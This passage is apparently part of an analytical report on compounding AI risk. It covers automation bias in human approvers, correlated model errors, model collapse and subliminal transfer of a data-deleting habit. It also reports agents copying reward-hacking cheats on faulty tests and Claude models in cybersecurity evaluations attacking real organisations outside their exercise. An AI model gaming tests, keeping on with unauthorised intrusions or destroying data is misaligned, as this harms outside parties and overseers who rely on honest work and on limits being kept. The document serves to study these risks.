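The researchers acknowledge that the design exaggerates the harm of ordinary advice, because real systems are right much more often. The result still matters for any question a system cannot answer, such as one about refund terms it was never given.

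Some studies found no evidence of careless use. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies that detected automation bias and four that did not. In all four, experts did tasks from their own work, while many of the nine paid online workers to judge matters they had no stake in. In a trial in real clinics, *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* could not distinguish the notes of doctors who had received a chatbot's assessment from those of doctors who had not. This makes it unlikely that the doctors copied the assessments wholesale, but it doesn't show what they would have done with a wrong one.

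A mammogram study described in the review *Augmentation or erosion?* is less consistent with this reassuring view. In the study, 27 radiologists rated 50 scans with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of scans rated correctly fell from 82 to 46 per cent among the most experienced readers and from 80 to 20 per cent among inexperienced ones. These were experts at a familiar task, though they knew that no patient's treatment depended on their ratings.

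### Why checking declines

As a system becomes more reliable, errors become rare and looking for them seldom pays. Suppose that reading a large refund request costs the retailer $1 in staff time, that a wrong refund costs $300, and that a careful reader catches 80 per cent of the wrong ones. The average saving from reading a request is then:

One request in 20 wrong: 0.05 × 0.8 × $300 = $12.00

One request in 500 wrong: 0.002 × 0.8 × $300 = $0.48

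Reading is clearly worthwhile in the first case, but in the second the effort outweighs the saving. The reader has even less reason to continue because the company gets the saving while the reader does the work. Someone who handles 600 requests a month would find only about one error among them.

The decline in checking can cancel out the improvement in the system. If 5 per cent of requests are wrong and the reader catches 80 per cent of those, 1 per cent of all requests are paid in error. If the system improves until only 1 per cent are wrong, but the reader stops reading, the figure is still 1 per cent. The calculation also assumes that the error rate stays low. It could rise sharply after a model update or when a fraudster finds a weakness, and a reader who had stopped checking would not catch the errors.

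Experiments have had trouble capturing this decline, perhaps because it takes longer than an experiment lasts. In the mammogram study, the first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, but there was no comparison group without them. *Bias in the Loop* (Beck, Eckman and colleagues, 2025) included such a comparison. In that study, 2,784 people checked figures that an AI had supposedly extracted from companies' emissions tables. Whether the first three figures were all right or all wrong made no meaningful difference to how well people checked the next seven. But three examples take only a few minutes, and an approver at work may see thousands of correct ones over several months.

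### Warnings, training and approval

If people are warned only that AI can make mistakes, they have to check every answer equally, which they will not do for long. A warning about a particular answer seems more useful. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* reports a trial in which 72 doctors reviewed six cases with advice from ChatGPT, and the advice for three of the cases contained planted errors. Some doctors also saw the model's usual accuracy and a traffic-light rating of each recommendation, based on assessments by three other models. They scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with a plausible range from 1.4 to 13.9. The trial tested both cues together, so it can't show which one helped. The ratings would fail whenever the other models made the same mistake as ChatGPT.

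Training has a weaker record. The 44 doctors in the earlier trial had all completed a 20-hour course that covered how to evaluate AI output critically, and flawed advice still misled them. The trial had no untrained doctors for comparison, so the course may still have helped somewhat. Brinsa reports that the Delaware lawyer chaired his firm's AI subcommittee and that the firm had an AI policy and had trained more than 200 employees, so a longer course seems unlikely to have helped him.

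Paying people for accuracy has had mixed effects. Beck and colleagues offered a bonus to the most accurate 10 per cent of their checkers and found no improvement. Shaw and Nave combined a small payment with immediate feedback on each answer, and the rate at which people rejected faulty advice rose from 20 to 42 per cent, according to PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds*. The feedback, which most office work doesn't offer, may have mattered more than the money because it showed people that the chatbot was sometimes wrong.

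Companies rely most on human approval to limit the risks of agents, and it often fails. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) let people write their own rules about which actions an agent could take alone and which it had to ask about. The agent carried out 148 actions that went beyond its task, and users had approved 133 of them when asked. Asking still provided some protection, since a standard human-in-the-loop design blocked more of these actions than the self-written rules did.

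*How Agents Ask for Permission* (2026), a review of commercial agents, warns that constant permission requests lead people to ignore warnings or grant too much access. A long record of approvals is therefore poor evidence that someone trusts an agent with good reason. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) suggests that the approvals may reflect habit, fatigue or a need to get on with the task, and recommends that permission requests show whether the user could undo the action.

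*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* cites measurements by Anthropic in which experienced users let agents act without approval more often but also interrupted them more often, so these users had not simply stopped paying attention. Working this way may be a better use of their attention than approving every command, as long as someone can undo the agent's actions.

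To keep approvers alert, *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recommends rotating people between tasks, monitoring for low-quality approvals and adding deliberate friction. That friction should not make refusing a request harder than accepting it. When Beck and colleagues required participants to type in the correct figure whenever they rejected one, participants rejected fewer figures and missed more errors. Overall accuracy did not fall, because they also rejected fewer correct figures, but the change is still harmful where a missed error does far more damage than a false alarm.

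Approvers also need to know enough to recognise a mistake. Beck and colleagues' checkers caught 82 per cent of misspelt or invented figures but only 31 per cent of errors that required an understanding of the rules for counting emissions to spot. Similarly, being alert would not help an approver who did not know the refund terms.

### Whether "careless" is the right word

Courts mostly hold professionals responsible for what they sign, whatever produced it. "Ignorance of the risks of AI usage is no longer an excuse," one US judge wrote while fining a lawyer $1,000, according to AFP's *Courts cracking down on error-strewn AI-assisted legal briefs* (2026). A lawyer's signature is useful to a court because it lets the judge rely on the lawyer's work without repeating it. Mata v. Avianca strongly supports holding lawyers responsible, since the lawyers defended the fake cases after others had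 questioned them. So does the Delaware case, in which the court spared the firm and ordered the lawyer to pay $2,500 himself.

Others argue that a lapse designers can predict is a fault in the design. Replit's agent is their strongest example, because a user's mistake should not be enough to expose a live database. The uninformative approval requests are another, since users cannot check what a prompt doesn't show. Specialist legal tools also made errors, at rates of 17 to 33 per cent, in a 2025 study cited by UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026), and a lawyer who pays for such a tool has some reason to expect better. Most of Charlotin's US entries involve people representing themselves, who have no professional training in checking citations and often cannot afford to hire someone who has.

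A British case suggests that careless use and product design can both contribute to an error. *AI ‘hallucinations’ in court?* (guestposter, 2026) quotes a Guardian report that a senior crown prosecutor cited a case that did not exist, and that two High Court judges called her explanation "unsatisfactory". The Guardian understood that the reference came from an AI answer that appeared during an internet search. She should have read the case before citing it. But Marcoccia and colleagues found that wrong advice made people less likely to say "I don't know", and that the effect was just as strong when the advice appeared automatically as when people asked for it. A company whose search engine shows everyone AI answers can therefore expect some wrong ones to be cited in court.

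Professional responsibility is a convincing basis for deciding who should face a penalty, but a much less convincing way to reduce errors, because people who have been trained and warned, and whose reputations are at stake, keep making them. A reviewer should therefore count predictable lapses as a source of risk even when a particular person is clearly to blame for one.

### The retailer's unread refunds

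Some months after the launch, the retailer starts sending refunds above $200, about 600 a month, to someone in customer service for approval. At first the approver opens the order and delivery records for each request, which takes about a minute. Almost every request is correct. After half a year without trouble, the approver spends four seconds on each request, which is too short to open either record.

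The employee who keeps the list of risk sources notices the change in approval times and decides to measure how often the approver misses errors. The managers agree to a test, and the employee tells the approver that tests will happen at some point. The employee then mixes 40 false requests into a month's work, marked so that the payment system will not pay them. Each request contradicts the delivery record. The approver accepts 36 of them, which puts the true share of missed errors between about 76 and 97 per cent.

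A new approver would face the same 600 requests and the same lack of errors, so the retailer changes the process instead. Ordinary software approves the requests that match the records. The approver gets only the others, with the conflicting entries shown beside the amount. The false requests continue every month, and the approver learns at once whether they caught each one.

The employee writes "large refunds approved without reading" on the list. The owner is the customer service manager, who decides how many requests the approver handles and what appears on the screen.

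## How the sources compound

The employee's list now has seven sources of risk. Adding up the expected loss from each one will underestimate the total if several sources act on the same refunds, because together they can cause losses that none of them would cause alone.

Sources of AI risk compound when they produce more risk together than the sum of what each would produce alone. Pearce and Greenland (2023), in *On causal and preventive interdependence*, give a hypothetical example of this kind of interaction from epidemiology. Among people exposed to neither asbestos nor smoking, 1 in 1,000 get lung cancer. Asbestos alone adds 4 cases per 1,000 and smoking alone adds 9. If the effects simply added up, 14 in 1,000 people with both exposures would get cancer, but 35 do. The other 21 cases occur only because both exposures are present.

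### A tool, a tendency and a trigger

Rothman and Greenland (2005), in *Causation and Causal Inference in Epidemiology*, define a sufficient cause as a minimal set of conditions that inevitably produces an outcome, and call each condition a component cause. Turning on a light, for example, takes a switch, wiring, a working bulb and a power supply. People tend to name the switch as the cause because flipping it is the last step, but the light would stay off if any of the other parts were missing.

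An AI agent often causes harm through a combination of a tool, a tendency and a trigger, such as the retailer's refund tool, the assistant's habit of giving way and a false claim. These need not arise at the same time. Rothman and Greenland describe a head injury that damages someone's balance and contributes to a broken hip years later, when the person walks on an icy path. Similarly, a tendency learned in training can do no harm for months, until a deployer connects a tool.

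*Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (Dang, Xie and Younis, 2026) compared agents that had the same tools but different tendencies, in a simulated environment where some tools could destroy data. An ordinary model irreversibly destroyed something in 6.4 per cent of episodes, while a version with an acquired habit of deleting did so in 33.9 per cent. With the same tools, the habit made irreversible destruction about five times as likely.

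The missing component can be as small as one sentence. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, Vaid (2026) gave agents programming problems whose tests they could pass only by breaking a rule against cheating. When the instructions said that code passing the tests counts as accepted, 30 of 68 agents working alone cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 cheated, but those agents worked in teams, which may also have affected the result.

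A system can cause harm even if every part works as intended. Chin draws on Charles Perrow's theory of "normal accidents", which holds that minor failures in complex, tightly connected systems sometimes combine in ways nobody foresaw. The retailer could test its prompt, filter and payment tool separately and find nothing wrong. For such cases, Chin recommends Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, which looks for unsafe interactions between parts as well as for broken parts.

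### Safeguards that fail together

A second safeguard is most valuable when it catches what the first one misses. If two filters each miss 10 per cent of attacks, only 1 per cent get past both when their misses are unrelated, but 10 per cent do when they miss the same attacks. Models from different companies learn from much of the same web text and go through similar post-training, so their mistakes are probably related.

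*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg et al., 2025) compared the wrong answers of 71 models on 14,042 multiple-choice questions. Each question had three wrong options, so two models that were both wrong would agree a third of the time by chance. They agreed 60 per cent of the time on average. On another set of questions, most of them with ten options, the figure for 349 models was 42 per cent, against 13 per cent by chance. Models from the same company agreed more often. But one pair from different companies, Google and Writer, gave the same answer to 99.87 per cent of the questions that both got wrong, and neither company has publicly described a link between the two.

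More accurate models shared more of their errors. According to the paper's regression, two models of average accuracy agree on about 60 per cent of the questions they both get wrong. For two models that are each one standard deviation more accurate, the figure is about 74 per cent:

0.602 + 0.055 + 0.054 + 0.026 ≈ 0.74

The two middle terms measure the effect of each model's accuracy, and the last measures the extra effect when both are accurate. Part of this increase may be an artefact of errors in the answer key. If the key is wrong, accurate models will agree on the correct answer and all be marked wrong.

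Shared errors matter to any company that uses one model to check another. A checker that compares its own answer with the first model's will miss any error the two models share. Kim and colleagues found that models acting as judges overrated less accurate models for this reason, especially models from the same company. However, the 60 per cent figure applies only to questions that both models got wrong, so it doesn't show how much more likely a second model is to fail when the first has failed. A company would have to measure that on its own cases.

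Firms that use similar models can also reject the same people. Kim and colleagues simulated up to 20 firms that ranked applicants for the same job and interviewed the top quarter. If the 20 firms' choices were unrelated, almost every applicant would get an interview somewhere. The share left out would be:

0.75^20 ≈ 0.003

When each firm used a randomly chosen language model, about 20 per cent of applicants got no interview. This figure exaggerates the harm, because sensible employers filling identical jobs would also agree about many applicants.

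*Monocultural Biases* (Bone, Stephany and del Rio-Chanona, 2026) traced some of this agreement to post-training. Ten open models chose between two job applicants, and the researchers varied one applicant's name and graduation date to signal race, sex and age. The share of applicants rejected by every model rose from 5.6 per cent before post-training to 17.3 per cent after it. Much of the new agreement probably came from better matching of skills and degrees to jobs, which is what employers want. But post-training also made the models 3.6 per cent less likely to call back older applicants, and the share rejected by every model ranged from 12.2 to 21.7 per cent across demographic groups. An employer that switched from one of these models to another could easily keep the same bias.

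A different kind of check therefore tends to help more than a second, similar model. A lookup in the retailer's delivery records can also fail, but a persuasive email does not affect it.

### Output that returns to training

Errors can build up over time if models are trained on earlier models' output or on people's ratings of it. The GPT-4o update used such ratings in training. Companies may also add generated text to training data deliberately, or collect it from the web with other text.

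Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, fine-tuned a small language model on Wikipedia text, trained its successor on the first model's output, and repeated the process several times. Later models predicted real text less well. Their perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, rose from 20 to 28. The researchers call this decline model collapse, and it begins with the loss of rare cases. Suppose that one customer email in 1,000 concerns a damaged violin, and that a model trained on such emails generates 1,000 new ones for its successor. The chance that none of them mentions a violin is:

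0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

If the successor learns only from those emails, it has no way to recover the missing complaint.

Keeping real data prevents the worst of this. Shumailov and colleagues found only minor degradation when each round included 10 per cent of the original data. Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, point out that training sets usually grow, so generated text joins the older data instead of replacing it. They trained sequences of small models on simple children's stories. Each generation was worse than the last when newly generated stories replaced the old ones, but not when the researchers kept both.

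A simple mathematical model explains the difference. With replacement, every round adds the same amount of error, so the total grows without limit. When data accumulate, the error added in round i shrinks in proportion to 1/i²:

1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + 1/16 + … ≈ 1.64

When generated data is added to the original data, the total error never exceeds about 1.64 times the error of the first round. If the datasets grow but contain only generated data, the error rises without limit, though slowly. Accumulation worked less well for images, where error rose slowly and details such as glasses disappeared from generated faces.

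*Strong Model Collapse* (2024), by contrast, finds that some harm persists when real and generated data are mixed, unless the generated share shrinks towards zero. The disagreement is partly over what "model collapse" means. In *Position*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) found eight definitions in 28 papers, ranging from any loss of accuracy to error that grows without limit. Schaeffer, who also co-wrote the paper on accumulating data, and his colleagues conclude that developers can readily avoid several of the best-known scenarios, but that the loss of rare cases is a real threat.

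Work from 2026 also suggests that model collapse depends on where the training data comes from. *Reviewing Model Collapse and Countermeasures* (2026) describes collapse as inevitable when models train only on generated data, but avoidable with a high enough share of real data. *When Does Model Collapse Occur in Structured Interactive Learning?* (2026) disputes that it is inevitable, showing that a model can learn entirely from another model's output and remain stable, as long as that other model draws on stable sources.

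Generated data can also pass on a model's habits without any visible sign, an effect called subliminal learning. In the original experiment, Cloud and colleagues (2025) instructed a "teacher" model to love owls and had it continue lists of numbers. They discarded any output that contained anything else, then fine-tuned a "student" from the same base model on the numbers. The student often acquired the preference for owls. Such data is harder to detect than 250 poisoned documents planted by an attacker, because someone might notice the documents' text but would find nothing odd in the numbers.

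Researchers disagree about how robust the effect is. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, attribute it to low-rank adaptation (LoRA), a form of fine-tuning that saves computation by training a small add-on and leaving the model's own weights unchanged. They found no transfer when they fine-tuned the whole model. The effect also depended on the system prompt. In one test, a student model trained by a teacher model that favoured wolves mentioned wolves in 50 per cent of answers when the system prompt matched the one used in training, and in 13 per cent without a system prompt. The rate before training was 9 per cent.

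Feng, Springer and colleagues (2026), in *Regularization Amplifies Subliminal Learning*, also found that the training method greatly affects how much of a trait transfers. The student of a cat-loving teacher named cats as its favourite animal 3 per cent of the time after full fine-tuning and 87 per cent of the time with the smallest LoRA add-on. But they reject the claim that LoRA is the cause, because other standard ways of keeping a model close to its starting point had the same effect. More data also strengthened the transfer. Companies routinely use all these techniques, so the effect's dependence on them does little to reduce the risk.

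Dang and colleagues used the same method to pass on a harmful habit, deleting, rather than a harmless fondness for cats. They fine-tuned a teacher model on 150 tasks where deletion was the right response, then had it produce 400 transcripts of harmless tasks. They discarded every transcript that matched any of 25 patterns, such as "erase" or "wipe". On ambiguous tasks, a student trained on the remaining transcripts chose a destructive action first 35.5 per cent of the time, compared with 1.2 per cent for the original model.

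Individual training runs behind that average ranged from 8.8 to 59.8 per cent, and every student used LoRA. The filter itself may also have left a pattern in the data, because it removed between 39 and 84 per cent of the teacher's transcripts but almost none of the comparison teachers'. The result still shows that screening for dangerous words is not enough. *Quantifying Subliminal Behavioral Transfer Ratios in Language Model Distillation* (2026) calls it an open question whether such effects build up when each student becomes the next teacher.

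### Cheating that spreads between agents

Bad habits can also pass between agents without any training. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, most of them copies of one OpenAI model, gpt-5.6-luna. Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty test that no correct solution could pass. The instructions told agents to stop and explain if they couldn't complete a task, and forbade tricks such as writing code that recognises the test and returns the expected answer. Agents in teams could open a shared record of their teammates' code, labelled accepted if it passed the tests and rejected if it failed.

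Only 7 per cent of agents cheated when they worked alone. In teams whose instructions explained how acceptance worked, 33 per cent cheated in the first round, when the record was still empty. After that, 94 per cent of agents who saw an accepted cheat in the record cheated too, compared with 4 per cent of those who saw only honest work.

To find the cause, Vaid showed agents the same cheat and changed only the record's description of it. Copying fell from 96 to 68 per cent when Vaid added a line stating that an audit had reversed the acceptance. In another experiment, an AI reviewer rejected 171 of 172 cheats, but of the 172 agents who then saw a cheat, 59 still cheated. Agents seem to treat acceptance as permission, while even a rejected cheat shows them a way to pass the test.

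Vaid also built networks of 256 agents in which each agent saw the code of six neighbours, without labels. One planted agent always cheated, and 64 planted agents always submitted honest code. On one problem, where the honest agents posted no warnings, the share of the remaining agents that cheated rose from 11 to 30 per cent over three rounds. Overall, 44 per cent of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2 per cent of the rest. But on a second problem none of the 3,055 agents cheated, so the spread depends heavily on the task.

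The habit of cheating lasted only as long as the conversation. Within one conversation, 70 per cent of agents that had seen a cheat accepted went on to cheat on a new problem with an empty record, compared with 32 per cent of those that had not. When a fresh agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the figures were 39 and 32 per cent. Starting new tasks with a fresh agent may therefore be an easy precaution.

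Models also differed greatly. One accepted cheat raised gpt-4.1's cheating rate from 9 to 86 per cent, while Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could have copied a cheat. All the tasks were programming problems with a faulty test, so the figures may not apply to other work. But they show that testing an agent alone can badly underestimate how often it will cheat in a team. If the retailer ran several assistants that shared notes on past claims, one wrongly paid claim might become a precedent for the others, though nobody has tested this.

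### Rare failures and many uses

If a failure occurs in one email in 100,000, the retailer would see it about once a month on average. Tests before the launch would almost certainly miss it, because the retailer would need about 300,000 test emails to have a 95 per cent chance of seeing it once. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so a failure that affects one user in a million each week would affect 500 people a week at that scale.

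Wider use of a system compounds other sources of risk when it makes them worse. If a system writes ten times as many emails at the same error rate, it makes ten times as many errors, but the risks have not compounded. They do compound when a system's popularity attracts more people who want to abuse it, or when a large volume of correct output encourages automation bias in the people who check it. All copies of a model also share its weaknesses, so a trick that works against one customer's system may work against thousands.

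The other mechanisms respond differently to larger models and wider reach:

| Mechanism | Larger or more capable models | Wider reach |
|---|---|---|
| Tool, tendency and trigger | Probably grows, because the model can operate more tools | Grows, because more users supply more triggers |
| Shared failures | Grows: Kim and colleagues found that more accurate models share more errors | Grows if more firms choose the same few models |
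| Hidden habits in generated data | Fell in tests by Dang and colleagues: 34 points above the original model at 8 billion parameters, 29 at 14 billion, 16 at 32 billion | Grows with the amount of generated data, according to Feng and colleagues |
| Model collapse | Depends on size, but not in a simple way, according to *Strong Model Collapse* | Grows as generated text replaces human text |
| Copied cheating | Differs between models, with no clear link to size | More links mean more exposure, but team size alone made no clear difference in tests by Vaid |

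The results for hidden habits are weak evidence about the effect of model size, because the model with 8 billion parameters came from a different family than the other two. For copied cheating, Vaid compared teams that had no cheat to copy. None of the 155 agents in teams of 7 cheated, and 2 of the 159 agents in teams of 256 did.

### Sources that offset each other

Combining sources of risk does not always make matters worse, and several safeguards are usually better than one, even if their weaknesses overlap. In Kim and colleagues' first dataset, when two models were both wrong, they gave different answers 40 per cent of the time, and a disagreement is enough to alert a person.

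Some sources weaken each other, which Pearce and Greenland call antagonism. Their example is drugs that make the blood dangerously acidic or alkaline. Either kind might kill a patient, but a careful combination might be harmless. In AI systems, a lack of skill can offset a bad tendency. Vaid notes that an agent may fail to copy a cheat because the cheat is too difficult. This protection disappears as models improve.

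Honest agents can also offset dishonest ones. When one of six teammates had cheated, 61 of 80 agents in Vaid's experiment also cheated. After one warning from an honest agent, 12 did, and after two warnings, 2 did. Timing mattered, because once a cheat had been accepted into the record, 82 per cent of agents cheated despite a warning.

Pearce and Greenland also count two causes as antagonistic when either alone would be enough to cause the harm. Suppose the assistant would pay a false claim, and staff would also pay it if the assistant passed it on. Fixing only one fault would save no money, and the two together do less harm than the sum of what each would do alone.

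Most of the evidence that these sources compound comes from experiments that researchers designed to produce the effect. Dang and colleagues deliberately trained a model to delete things, Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, and Kim and colleagues simulated their job market. The mechanisms are real, but their typical size outside the laboratory is unknown because measurements from systems in ordinary use are scarce. A single company would struggle to measure the effect itself, because samples of the usual size are often too small to show whether a joint effect exceeds the sum of the separate effects.

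### The retailer's 200 fraudulent emails

Invented figures for the retailer show how far a reassuring estimate can be from the truth. Each month 200 fraudulent emails arrive, and a filter that checks every email first misses 10 per cent of them. Without the filter, 5 per cent of the fraudulent emails would fool the model. For simplicity, suppose an approver now looks at every refund.

If the filter and the model fail independently, one fraudulent claim a month gets past both:

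200 × 0.10 × 0.05 = 1

But an email that reads like an honest customer's complaint will tend to fool both. If 30 per cent of the emails that the filter misses also fool the model, six get through:

200 × 0.10 × 0.30 = 6

The number cannot exceed ten, because only 5 per cent of the 200 emails can fool the model. The filter is still worth having, because without it all ten would reach the approver.

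An attentive approver who stops 80 per cent of the six leaves 1.2 successful frauds a month, compared with 4.8 for an inattentive one who stops 20 per cent. The second figure may be higher in practice, since the approver the employee tested earlier caught only 4 of 40 false requests. If a popular post about the shop then doubles the number of attempts, 9.6 frauds a month get past the inattentive approver.

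The employee had first assumed that failures were independent and the approver was attentive, which gave an estimate of 0.2 successful frauds a month, or one every five months. The final estimate is 48 times as high. The table shows how much each change contributes, depending on the starting point.

| Change | Frauds added to the first estimate (0.2) by this change alone | Frauds prevented by undoing only this change in the final case (9.6) |
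|---|---|---|
| The same emails fool the filter and the model | 1.0 | 8.0 (83%) |
| The approver is inattentive | 0.6 | 7.2 (75%) |
| Attempts double | 0.2 | 4.8 (50%) |

Adding the separate increases to the first estimate gives 2.0 frauds a month. The other 7.6 come from the sources acting together. Inattention, for instance, adds only 0.6 frauds a month when few false claims reach the approver, but 3.6 when six get past the filter and the model.

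The percentages in the last column add up to 208 because a case that needs more than one cause counts towards each of them. Rothman and Greenland illustrate this with hypothetical rates of head and neck cancer. Among people who both smoke and drink, 12 in 100,000 develop the disease each year. The rate would be 3 if they didn't smoke and 4 if they didn't drink, so smoking accounts for 75 per cent of the cases and drinking for 67 per cent, which also adds up to more than 100. *The causal pie model* describes a light that needs five things to shine. Each is 100 per cent responsible for the light, which makes 500 per cent in all.

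Such percentages show what each remedy would achieve by itself, so they can't be used to divide the blame for a loss between the retailer, the provider and the approver. The retailer also can't add them to find the combined effect of several remedies. Making the failures independent and the approver attentive would prevent 96 per cent of the 9.6 frauds, not the 158 per cent obtained by adding the two separate percentages.

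The 30 per cent is the least certain number in the calculation. The employee can measure it by running known frauds through the filter and the model separately and counting the emails that both miss. But only about 20 frauds a month get past the filter. If the model missed six of those, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from 12 to 54 per cent, so the employee would need several months of cases for a useful estimate.

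Removing the assistant's ability to pay on the basis of an email alone would stop all fraud by this route, whatever the filter, the model and the approver do, so this remedy doesn't depend on that estimate. The assistant could still read the email and prepare the claim, but the payment software would wait until the carrier confirmed a loss or the warehouse recorded a return. Staff would handle claims that no record can settle, such as a vase that arrived broken. Those customers would wait longer, and staff would sometimes approve false claims.

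The employee adds "the same frauds fool the filter and the model" to the list and names the retailer as owner, because the retailer chose to use the filter and the model together. The employee also adds a column showing which other entries each source must combine with to cause a loss. The refund tool appears in that column on almost every line about fraud.

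## Tracing an incident back to its sources

The retailer's estimates cover losses that might happen. After a loss, the employee needs to find out which conditions produced it, and the cause may be an unlikely combination of them. The same procedure works for a single bad refund and for an AI model that breaks into a real company's computers.

### Five steps

1. Build a timeline from records made at the time, covering what the model received, what it produced, what each tool did and what each person saw.
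2. List every condition of design, training and human behaviour that was in place.
3. Ask of each condition whether the harm would have happened without it.
4. Where possible, rerun the event with that one condition changed.
5. Write down what remains unsettled, and why.

Suppose the retailer refunded $260 for a coffee machine that the customer had in fact received. The customer reported the parcel missing and then sent two angry emails. The assistant requested the refund after the second one, and the approver accepted it within four seconds. The timeline has to start months earlier, when someone wrote "keep customers satisfied" into the prompt.

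The list of conditions should include those that everyone at the shop considers normal, such as approving a refund in four seconds. Several conditions will turn out to have been necessary for the loss. The shop would have kept its money if the customer had told the truth, if the payment software had checked the delivery record, or if the approver had opened that record.

For the assistant's part, the employee can repeat the earlier test of the prompt on this one case, putting the same emails through 50 times because the output varies from run to run. Say the assistant requests the refund in 41 runs, but in only 24 of 50 when the employee removes the instruction to keep customers satisfied. If the instruction never discourages a refund, it made the difference in this share of the runs that ended in one:

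(41 − 24) / 41 ≈ 0.41

There is therefore about a 41 per cent chance that this refund would not have happened without the instruction. With so few runs, the true figure could plausibly be anywhere from 20 to 57 per cent. More runs would narrow that range, but they could not show whether this particular refund depended on the instruction.

The employee can't rerun the approver's decision, because the approver now knows about the coffee machine, but the earlier test with 40 false requests is a reasonable substitute. If the provider has updated the model since the refund, the reruns used a slightly different assistant. The employee notes that this is unsettled.

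Accident investigators have a more established method called CAST (Causal Analysis based on System Theory). Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, based it on STAMP, her model of accidents as failures of control rather than chains of component failures. Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis, which Chin recommends for finding unsafe interactions in advance, comes from the same model. In CAST, the investigator maps who or what controls each part of a system, up to managers and regulators, then asks what each should have done to prevent the loss and why their actions seemed reasonable at the time.

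CAST is better than the five steps at finding organisational causes, such as a manager who gives one approver 600 requests a month, and a CAST map is a good way to fill in the list of conditions. However, CAST does not measure how much each condition mattered. Investigators can often restart an AI model from the minute before its mistake, which is impossible with a plane crash, so reruns should have a larger role in AI investigations.

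### Four tests that reached real systems

Before releasing its Claude models, Anthropic tests how well they can hack. In a capture-the-flag exercise, the model has to break into a computer set up for the purpose and find hidden data. After OpenAI disclosed on July 21, 2026 that its models had broken out of an isolated test, Anthropic searched about 141,000 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, published on July 30, reported three incidents in which Claude had entered the systems of real organisations.

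Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), published on September 9, added a fourth incident that the first search had missed. By then the company had scanned about 481 million transcripts, including some from training, and found nothing else as serious.

| Model | How it left the exercise | What it did | Why it stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Found credentials that also gave access to the real internet | Published a malicious software package, which 15 outside machines installed, and entered a security company's database | The session timed out |
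| Claude Opus 4.7, in four runs | Found a real company with almost the same name as its fictional target | Downloaded user records and, in the most aggressive run, deleted an account | The company's system stopped responding |
| An internal research model | Went looking for its target after the target shut down | Entered one outside system and downloaded files | It recognised a real company |
| An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Accidentally cut off its own target and could not quit | Entered an outside machine and read one person's details | It used up its computing allowance |

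Anthropic believes all 15 machines belonged to security companies that install new packages to check them. Even the timeline was hard to get right, and a day after publishing the assessment, the company corrected how long the package had been online (less than an hour) and how many systems the internal model had entered.

The four incidents shared several conditions. The test environment was connected to the internet by mistake, which *Anthropic says Claude models accessed real systems in tests* (Tarre, 2026) attributes to a misunderstanding between Anthropic and its evaluation partner, Irregular. The prompts told the models that they had no internet access, and did not limit which systems they could attack. Anthropic had turned off the filters that block hacking, as is usual in such tests. The models misread or ignored signs that they had reached systems outside the exercise, and kept going.

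In two of the incidents, the model also could not finish its task as intended. The internal model's target was set to run for only 24 hours, and the Opus 4.6 version had made its own target unreachable. The Opus 4.6 version tried to abort, but a fault in Anthropic's software prevented it. It tried to give up seven more times during the run.

### What the reruns showed

To test these conditions, Anthropic cut a transcript at a chosen point, edited what the model had just received and let the model continue from there. In longer reruns, another Claude model simulated the outside computers' responses. A language model then judged whether the harmful action followed. Anthropic ran these tests on the first three incidents it had found.

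Mythos 5 had repeatedly written that the internet it had reached was simulated. If that belief explained its conduct, evidence against it should have changed what the model did. The researchers restarted the model from just before it committed to publishing the package and added signs that the systems were real. The share of runs in which it wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11 to 88 per cent, but it took actions outside the exercise in about 45 per cent of runs with or without those signs. It abandoned its original plan only when a line stated unambiguously that the host was live on the public internet. Even then, in 22 per cent of those runs, it looked for a simulated place to publish the package.

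Opus 4.7 responded to a different kind of evidence. The table shows what it did to the real company's system after each change:

| Change to the transcript | Only read pages or data | Tried to change data, get past a login or scan the system |
|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 21% |
| A record showing that the company was years old | 50% | 17% |
| A notice on the system that access was not permitted | 21% | 2% |
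| A note to the model prohibiting access | 0% | 0% |

Opus 4.7 had already recognised that the company was real, so more proof made no difference. It had assumed it was allowed to attack because the company was reachable from the exercise and the names matched. A clear list of permitted targets would probably have prevented most of the damage.

Such a list might not have been enough to stop Mythos 5. A reminder to stay within the named targets stopped it in 90 per cent of reruns when given immediately before its next action, but in only 40 per cent when three of its own turns came in between. Anthropic suspects a "momentum effect", in which the model continues a course of action largely because it has already started. A rule in the opening prompt would have been more than 60 actions back when Mythos 5 chose its plan, although the rule might have kept it from considering the plan at all.

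The internal model's behaviour depended heavily on whether it was allowed to stop. When the researchers changed its instructions to let it end a broken task without penalty, it gave up every time within four turns of finding its target gone. In the original run, it had stopped attacking after it recognised a real company's name, but in reruns from that moment it backed off within ten actions only 5.5 per cent of the time. An investigator with only the original transcript would have thought the model more careful than it usually was.

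Anthropic's filters for its public models would have blocked all three incidents, so the incidents also depended on turning those filters off. But the exercise's own instructions would have triggered the filters and ended the test almost immediately. A test of hacking ability has to run without them, and something else, such as an isolated network, has to contain the model.

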